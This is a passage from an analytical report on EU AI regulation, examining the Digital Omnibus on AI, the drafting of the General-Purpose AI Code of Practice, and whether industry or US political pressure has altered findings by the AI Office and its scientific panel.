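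The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor shared some of these concerns in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They supported simpler rules in principle but worried about the effect of the delay on fundamental rights. They also opposed the Commission's plan to stop requiring companies to register systems that the companies themselves had judged not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept a shorter version of the registration duty, so outsiders can still see which companies have exempted themselves.

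Several governments objected to giving the Office so much control. Estonia called the Office's exclusive competence "legally questionable", because the draft didn't explain why national authorities would be inadequate and applied even to cases confined to one country. Ireland, where many large American technology companies have their European headquarters, first wanted to see whether the division of work between the Commission and national authorities under the Digital Services Act had worked. For AI in very large platforms, it suggested that the Office step in only if the national authority hadn't acted.

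Those governments were defending their own authorities' powers, and Ireland has an economic interest in keeping supervision of these companies at home. Their objections still matter for independence, because a chatbot case that moves from a national authority to the AI Office goes to a body that Article 70's duty of independence doesn't cover. The Office may well have more expertise, though, and be better able to stand up to a large company.

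Lawmakers accepted some of the governments' requests. Austria wanted the Office to be required, rather than merely allowed, to consult other authorities where appropriate, and the final text requires it. Poland asked for national involvement when the Office needs access to a public authority's AI system, and the relevant national authority must now assist. The Netherlands wanted national authorities to keep a role in areas such as policing and migration, which the exceptions partly provide. These changes let national officials see more of the Office's work, but don't let them stop it from closing a case.

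Other critics thought the Omnibus did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has only postponed an argument about the substance of the rules. Renaissance Numérique, by contrast, recommended in June that lawmakers not slow down the regulation of high-risk systems. If standards aren't ready by late 2027, both sides will probably reopen the debate.

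### The Ombudsman and the missing impact assessment

The European Ombudsman found serious faults in how the Commission had prepared other urgent proposals, but has not ruled on the Digital Omnibus on AI. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) covered three cases: a package reducing companies' sustainability duties, two proposals on migrant smuggling, and changes to farm policy. Only the sustainability package, known as Omnibus I, was part of the simplification drive. The Ombudsman published her recommendation on 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus.

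The Commission's own rules normally require it to assess the likely effects of an important proposal and consult the public. It skipped these steps in all three cases because it considered the proposals urgent. For Omnibus I, it cited the Draghi report and the deteriorating economy. It also gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. Anjinho concluded that the shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration, or poor conduct by an EU institution.

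The Commission promised to record and explain such exceptions in future. In April 2026 it listed the factors that could make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho called this too vague in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which closed the cases in June. She remained concerned that the Commission could use its political priorities to justify rushed lawmaking.

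The AI Omnibus had no impact assessment either, but the Commission gave a different reason. It described the amendments as "technical in nature" and argued there were no alternatives worth comparing. It had also consulted more widely than in the cases Anjinho criticised. Its call for evidence on the whole digital package drew 513 responses, and it published a staff paper on the expected effects with the proposal. In the farm case, the equivalent paper appeared more than nine months after the proposal, when the law was already in force.

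The claim that there were no real alternatives is weak. Lawmakers replaced the flexible start date with fixed ones, kept the registration duty that the Commission wanted to delete, and wrote the Office's powers into the law. The Commission could have compared these options in advance. An assessment might also have estimated how many high-risk systems would permanently escape the rules because of the delay. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* pointed out that by the final stage of the negotiations it was too late for a proper assessment.

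Future simplification laws could follow the same route. Under its new approach, the Commission distinguishes major proposals from "targeted initiatives", which adjust a law without significantly changing its aims. It may require less preparation for targeted initiatives, and could easily have classed the AI Omnibus as one. Anjinho has not yet taken a position on the distinction because the details are unclear.

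Her findings are only weak evidence about the AI Office. They concern the drafting of laws, mostly by departments other than DG CONNECT, and a Commission that rushes a proposal for political reasons won't necessarily tamper with a test result. But they show that the Commission has set aside its own procedures for gathering evidence when its leaders wanted quick results. The AI Office's procedures for evaluating models also come largely from the Commission, and the Omnibus did not limit the Commission's power over them.

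## Has political or industry pressure changed what either body finds?

The public evidence doesn't show that pressure has changed a finding by the AI Office or the scientific panel, but very few of their findings are public. In the best-documented case, the drafting of the Code of Practice, AI companies got some of the changes they wanted, and the drafters had defensible reasons for most of them. Pressure from the US government has probably affected when the Commission acts against American companies. In the two closest precedents, the cases against Google and X, the Commission still confirmed breaches it had provisionally found before Donald Trump returned to office.

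### A test for a pressured finding

A finding is pressured if someone changes, withholds or delays it for reasons other than the evidence. An open political decision to regulate less, such as the Digital Omnibus on AI, doesn't count.

Suppose the Office's evaluators write in a draft that a model gives novices "substantial" help in making a toxin, because 12 of the 20 people who used it completed a harmless version of the task, but the published report calls the help "limited". The evidence explains the new wording if, between the two versions, a colleague tested a comparison group and found that 11 of 20 people completed the task with an ordinary search engine. If the only thing that happened in that time was a phone call from a trade official, pressure is the more likely explanation. Someone who read only the published report couldn't tell whether evidence or pressure had changed the wording.

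To tell them apart, an investigator would need the dated drafts, the test results available at each date, and a record of who contacted the evaluators and what they asked for. If there was a delay, the investigator would also want to know what work the staff did during it. The Office's descriptions of similar results for other companies would also help.

Interested parties are sometimes right, and a company that objects to a badly designed test gives the testers a reason to change it, even if the company profits from the change. A useful question is whether the testers would have made the same change if an academic with nothing to gain had made the argument. Even if the answer is yes for every change, the text as a whole may still shift in companies' favor if they get far more chances to argue their case than anyone else.

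### Who drafted the Code, and who had access to them

Thirteen outside experts drafted the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office selected them, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists expertise and the absence of financial interests among the selection criteria. The Office also organised the drafting, and the Commission and the AI Board had to approve the Code.

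Outsiders can apply the test to the Code more easily than to anything else connected with the Office, because the drafters published successive drafts and explained many of their changes. The Code isn't a finding about any model, and the Office didn't write it, but the drafters had to judge which dangers come specifically from the most advanced models, and that is partly a factual question.

About 1,000 people took part, but not on equal terms. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, describes workshops where model providers met the chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. Most other participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote for the ones they liked, and they couldn't unmute themselves. Sources told the investigators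 that they never received minutes of the provider workshops. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them to expect only minor changes.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the third draft, which lists provider workshops as part of the process. A better defence would be that the drafters needed to know how companies test their models, and only the companies could tell them. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the plenary meetings, but Google did not account for the workshops.

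The Office also hired consultants with ties to the industry. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Accenture, which works with several model providers, had bought the second contractor, Intellera. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June 2025 that campaigners would complain to the European Ombudsman.

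The consultants mostly handled communications and meetings, but sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments. The second draft alone received 336 submissions, so a busy drafter might well rely on a summary. If a summary left out an awkward objection, an outsider would find the omission very hard to detect.

### The list of systemic risks

Two changes to the Code matter most here: what it did with discrimination, and when it required companies to use outside evaluators.

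| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Outside evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Providers must assess it | Yes, with exceptions, such as for models similar to existing ones |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a separate list for "potential consideration" | Yes, from November 2025, unless the model is similarly safe or the provider can't find a qualified assessor |
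| Final text, July 2025 | Providers must consider the risk of discrimination, but they judge whether it is systemic | Yes, with similar exceptions and no later start date |

The first draft had also treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control (DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*). Google and Microsoft then argued in confidential papers, in identical wording, that discrimination belonged among the optional risks, and the third draft moved it there.

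The drafters gave a legal reason. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A simple program that sorts job applications can discriminate against women, so discrimination doesn't depend on one of the most advanced models. The drafters said the risks they had removed were serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation dealt with them better.

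Critics also made a legal argument. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, blamed a narrow interpretation that required high-impact capabilities to cause the risk. It pointed out that the AI Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks.

Several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act agreed. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention" of the negotiators. They accused the drafters of confusing how a model is classified with which risks its provider must assess. A model's capabilities help to decide whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class, but in their view the provider of any model in that class has to assess all the systemic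 risks it poses, including risks to fundamental rights.

The timing makes pressure plausible. Discrimination was on the mandatory list in December but not in March, although the legal definition hadn't changed. The drafters cited no new evidence that discrimination by advanced models was less common or less harmful than they had thought. In the meantime, they had received lobbying papers and hundreds of comments.

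But the drafters seem to have believed their argument. When the text was finished in July, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter published a statement alongside it (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), urging the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They would have had little reason to volunteer this if they had given in to the companies against their own judgement.

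The drafters also kept risks that parts of the industry disliked. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". The drafters' reasoning wasn't perfectly consistent, because they kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list even though a fairly weak model can also write persuasive lies. They could reply that a more capable model can adapt its lies to one person over a long conversation. But someone could make a similar case about discrimination, for example that a very capable model could make unfair decisions in ways that are harder to detect.

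The arguments for removing discrimination therefore explain the drafters' decision better than pressure alone does, though the companies probably helped those arguments succeed. The removal wouldn't meet the test for a pressured finding, because the drafters changed how they read a law and not their account of what models do.

The final text partly reversed this. Providers must now consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, when they list possible systemic risks. The text also names capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a possible source of risk. Providers then judge for themselves which risks on their list are systemic, but they must always assess the four named risks.

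No new evidence seems to explain this change either. The negotiators' letter and protests from civil society are more likely causes. If lobbying by Google counts as pressure, so does a letter from politicians asking the Commissioner to reject any Code that ignores their concerns. Google and the politicians could both claim to be correcting a legal mistake.

### Outside evaluation

The drafters were open about listening to companies on outside evaluation. Stakeholders had told them that there weren't enough good evaluators, so the third draft delayed the requirement until November 2025. It also let providers reject an evaluator who wouldn't protect confidential information, even if that left them without one. Some stakeholders objected that the AI Office might be an evaluator, and the drafters answered that the Office need not have any role before a model's release.

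The drafters could check the claim that evaluators were scarce, and it was probably true. Only a few organisations had tested the most advanced models, and in 2026 the AI Office was still working out how to judge evaluators' qualifications. An academic with no stake in the matter could easily have raised the same problem, so the evidence explains the grace period fairly well.

It explains some of the other changes less well. The second draft had required companies to assess whether they were following their own safety frameworks. The drafters dropped this from the third draft after "many stakeholders, in particular providers" complained of paperwork. They also narrowed a duty to publish safety frameworks and reports on individual models, so that it applied only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce a risk. They did this to match the AI Act more closely, although they acknowledged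 that publishing such documents was already common in the industry. There may still have been a legal reason to narrow the duty, since a code meant to show compliance with a law shouldn't demand much more than the law does. But the duty can't have burdened companies very much if many were already publishing the documents.

The final text strengthened some parts of the third draft and weakened others. It dropped the grace period from the provision on outside evaluation, restored a check on whether companies were following their frameworks, and lengthened the suggested public search for evaluators from two weeks to 20 business days. But it lets a company delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings about a released model for 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, instead of 30 calendar days.

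Neither industry groups nor advocates of stricter rules were satisfied with the final code of practice. Industry groups had called the third draft's external assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. A coalition had wanted mandatory third-party testing for models that could pose systemic risk (CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*), and WITNESS regretted in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the final text lacked a stronger requirement. In Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, The Future Society complained that "providers got what they wanted", while a technology trade association still found the burden on providers disproportionate.

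Lobby groups on each side have a reason to complain about almost any compromise, because the next revision may start from it. Criticism from both sides is therefore a worse guide to whether a text is about right than the drafters' reasons and the evidence behind them.

### Ten weeks late

The AI Act called for the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. The US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter against the Code in late April, and that timing is consistent with this explanation.

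But the process was already behind schedule by then. The third draft had been due in the week of 17 February and came out on 11 March (Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). In it, the chairs warned that they would need more time and that the text was not yet as clear as they expected the final version to be. They also made substantive changes before July. Ordinary drafting work could account for much of the delay.

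The companies' conduct during those weeks is a bigger concern. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claim that the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest version of the Code. Paul Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post in the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked for The Future Society, which wanted a stronger Code. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't give evidence for this claim. The Commission had denied favouritism two months earlier, so its denial doesn't directly answer them. Minutes of the meetings and a dated copy of the text that the companies saw would help settle the matter.

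Nemitz and Oueslati also explain why the companies had so much leverage. The Code was voluntary, and some officials had come to judge its success by whether large American companies signed. Each company could therefore ask for concessions in return for signing. Meta had announced in February that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final.

OpenAI would have less of this leverage over a test of its model, because the AI Office's conclusions count whether or not the company endorses them. It could make the work harder by supplying documents slowly or disputing every result, but since August 2026 it has risked a fine if it refuses to cooperate. The Code is therefore better evidence of how the Commission negotiates with companies than of how its evaluators would treat them.

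The delay was also limited. The Code still appeared before providers' duties began on 2 August, and the Commission refused to postpone those duties (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*), so any attempt by Washington or the companies to make the rules for models start later failed.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government has objected to the EU's digital laws, and to the Code in particular. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The same month, the administration threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a Bloomberg report that the US Mission sent a letter in April calling the Code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed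 that it had received a letter.

Pressure increased that December, after the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network. The US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among its examples. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former Commissioner, and four campaigners against online disinformation and hate from entering the United States. It accused them of trying to make American platforms censor opinions.

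The travel bans could matter more to the panel than the tariff threats do. The Commission can weigh a tariff on European cars against other interests, but a travel ban falls on one person. Many panel members work in a field whose leading companies are in California, and a professor banned for supporting an alert would lose access to conferences and laboratories there. Nothing suggests that Washington has threatened a panel member, but someone deciding whether to draft a harsh alert about an American model might think of Breton's ban.

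The pressure may now be easing. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss it with the new Congress. If the Commission becomes much bolder with American companies in 2027 without new evidence against them, that would suggest Washington had been holding it back. It would be evidence about the AI Office's evaluators only if the Commission's findings changed as well as its fines.

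### Google and X

In September 2025 trade concerns seem to have delayed a fine on Google. The Commission had been investigating whether Google used its control of advertising technology, the software that sells space on websites, to favour its own services. It planned to announce a fine on 1 September. According to press reports, it postponed the announcement after Maroš Šefčovič, the Commissioner for trade, objected. The EU was waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars, as the two sides had agreed that summer.

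Four days later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. Trump immediately threatened to respond with a trade investigation.

The Commission's view of what Google had done wrong barely changed. In June 2023, when Joe Biden was president, it told Google its preliminary view that the company was favouring its own advertising exchange, and it confirmed this in 2025. If political caution affected the case, it more likely affected the remedy. In 2023 the Commission suggested that only selling part of the business would solve the problem, but in 2025 it let Google propose its own solution first, while keeping a sale as a possibility.

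The case against X is a closer parallel, because DG CONNECT, which handles cases under the Digital Services Act, answers to Virkkunen, as the AI Office does. The Commission opened the case in December 2023. In July 2024 it provisionally found that X's blue check marks misled users, that its database of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted data. In December 2025 the Commission confirmed all three breaches and fined X €120 million.

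These cases suggest that politics can affect the timing of a decision, and perhaps its severity, without changing the finding. X was fined 17 months after the preliminary findings against it, and critics suspected that trade talks were one reason it took that long. But such investigations are often slow, and Google was fined more than two years after the preliminary findings in its case.

The cases are weaker evidence of how the AI Office would behave, because the Commission had published a summary of its preliminary findings in both before Trump returned to office, so any retreat would have been obvious. The Office has no duty to publish an early version of a model evaluation. If it announces a test result only as part of a decision, a Commissioner who delays the decision for trade reasons will also delay the result. Although a four-day delay would hardly matter, one of four months could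 leave a dangerous model on the market without any warning.

The facts were also fairly clear, since anyone could see that X sold its check marks to users without properly verifying who they were. The Commission was also investigating whether X did enough about illegal content and manipulation, which is much harder to judge, and it had not decided that question when it imposed the fine. That may be because the question is difficult, or because officials wanted to avoid an argument with Washington about free speech. Evaluations of AI models will often involve questions that are similarly hard to judge. Neither case can show whether officials decided against opening other investigations.

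### Evidence and pressure on the other side

The Commission seems open to finding problems, since it sent its 2026 requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic while Trump was still threatening the EU over its digital rules.

These requests are only weak evidence about findings, because the Office could ask excellent questions and still describe the replies too favorably.

The choice of panel members also suggests that the Commission did not plan to keep the experts quiet. It appointed Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It had already seen how he handled pressure while helping to draft the Code. In February 2025, he expected hefty pressure as the text neared completion, and he spoke of political pressure "to dilute or even eliminate the AI Act" (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models*). He also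 rejected some of the criticism of the draft.

Someone with Bengio's reputation can speak publicly and get attention whether or not the Commission renews his term. Less famous panel members can't count on that attention, and an alert needs 31 votes. The appointments are therefore good evidence of the Commission's intentions in June 2026, but weaker evidence of how the panel will vote.

Critics have gained influence elsewhere too. In November 2026 the Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of CDT's European branch, as one of its two co-chairs. Her organisation had attacked the third draft, and she can now question the Office regularly.

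Safety campaigners and MEPs also put pressure on the Office. In July 2026 think tanks, MEPs and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter urging it to use its powers as soon as concerns arise, according to The Next Web. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, called the Hugging Face breach a warning about two of the four systemic risks and said "we got lucky this time". In November campaigners called for full enforcement in their letter to EU leaders.

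Most of this pressure concerns decisions, but it could affect findings too. Suppose an evaluator thinks the breach is strong evidence of one company's poor security but weak evidence about whether people can control such models in general. That conclusion would be unpopular in the weeks after the incident, and the evaluator might use stronger words to avoid looking complacent. A finding that overstated the danger for this reason would fail the test just as clearly as one that understated it under pressure from Google.

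The US government can threaten tariffs, and a large AI company can employ more policy staff than all the civil-society groups following the Code. Campaigners mostly have letters, press coverage and allies in Parliament. But they work in the same professional circles as many of the experts on the panel and in the safety unit, and those experts may care more about campaigners' opinion of them than about anything a trade official says.

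### What insiders have said

The drafters of the safety chapter published a statement in July 2025, after working with the AI Office for nine months, that is the closest thing to inside testimony about it. They praised the staff as exceptional but said that expectations and incentives in the Office forced staff to keep meeting urgent deadlines. As a result, they said, it was "nobody's job" to follow the latest developments in AI and consider what they meant for the Office's work.

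The drafters didn't accuse anyone of interfering with a conclusion. They said that people who are always rushing to meet deadlines have no time to look for dangers nobody has asked them about. An outsider could mistake the result for political caution. The drafters recommended a separate foresight unit to look for such dangers, and wanted the AI Safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

Other accounts relate less directly to the Office's findings. Anonymous sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that organisers of the Code's meetings sometimes avoided controversial questions. Nemitz knew the Commission well, but his senior posts there were outside the AI Office. None of these accounts describes an evaluator or panel member softening a conclusion to please someone.

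Silence from the staff wouldn't be strong evidence that pressure hasn't changed findings, because EU officials need permission to disclose unpublished information about their work, even after they leave. The Staff Regulations protect those who report serious wrongdoing through official channels, but an evaluator who softened a finding from "substantial" to "limited" to avoid an argument has no one else's wrongdoing to report. Panel members are freer to speak about pressure, as long as they keep documents and deliberations confidential.

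An anonymous survey would be a better source. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, sent one to nearly 6,000 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration. Almost a fifth of the roughly 1,000 who replied said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately leave out or alter information or conclusions. Scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the true proportion could have been much lower. Even so, the survey collected reports of pressure that the agency's published documents would not have shown.

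The third draft of the Code suggested that AI companies survey their staff anonymously to check whether they felt comfortable raising concerns about risk. The AI Office could ask its own evaluators the same question, and the panel's chair could ask the other 59 members. Anonymity would be hard to keep in a unit of about 40 people if the results included job titles or areas of expertise, so it would be better for an outside body such as the Ombudsman to run the survey and publish only the totals.
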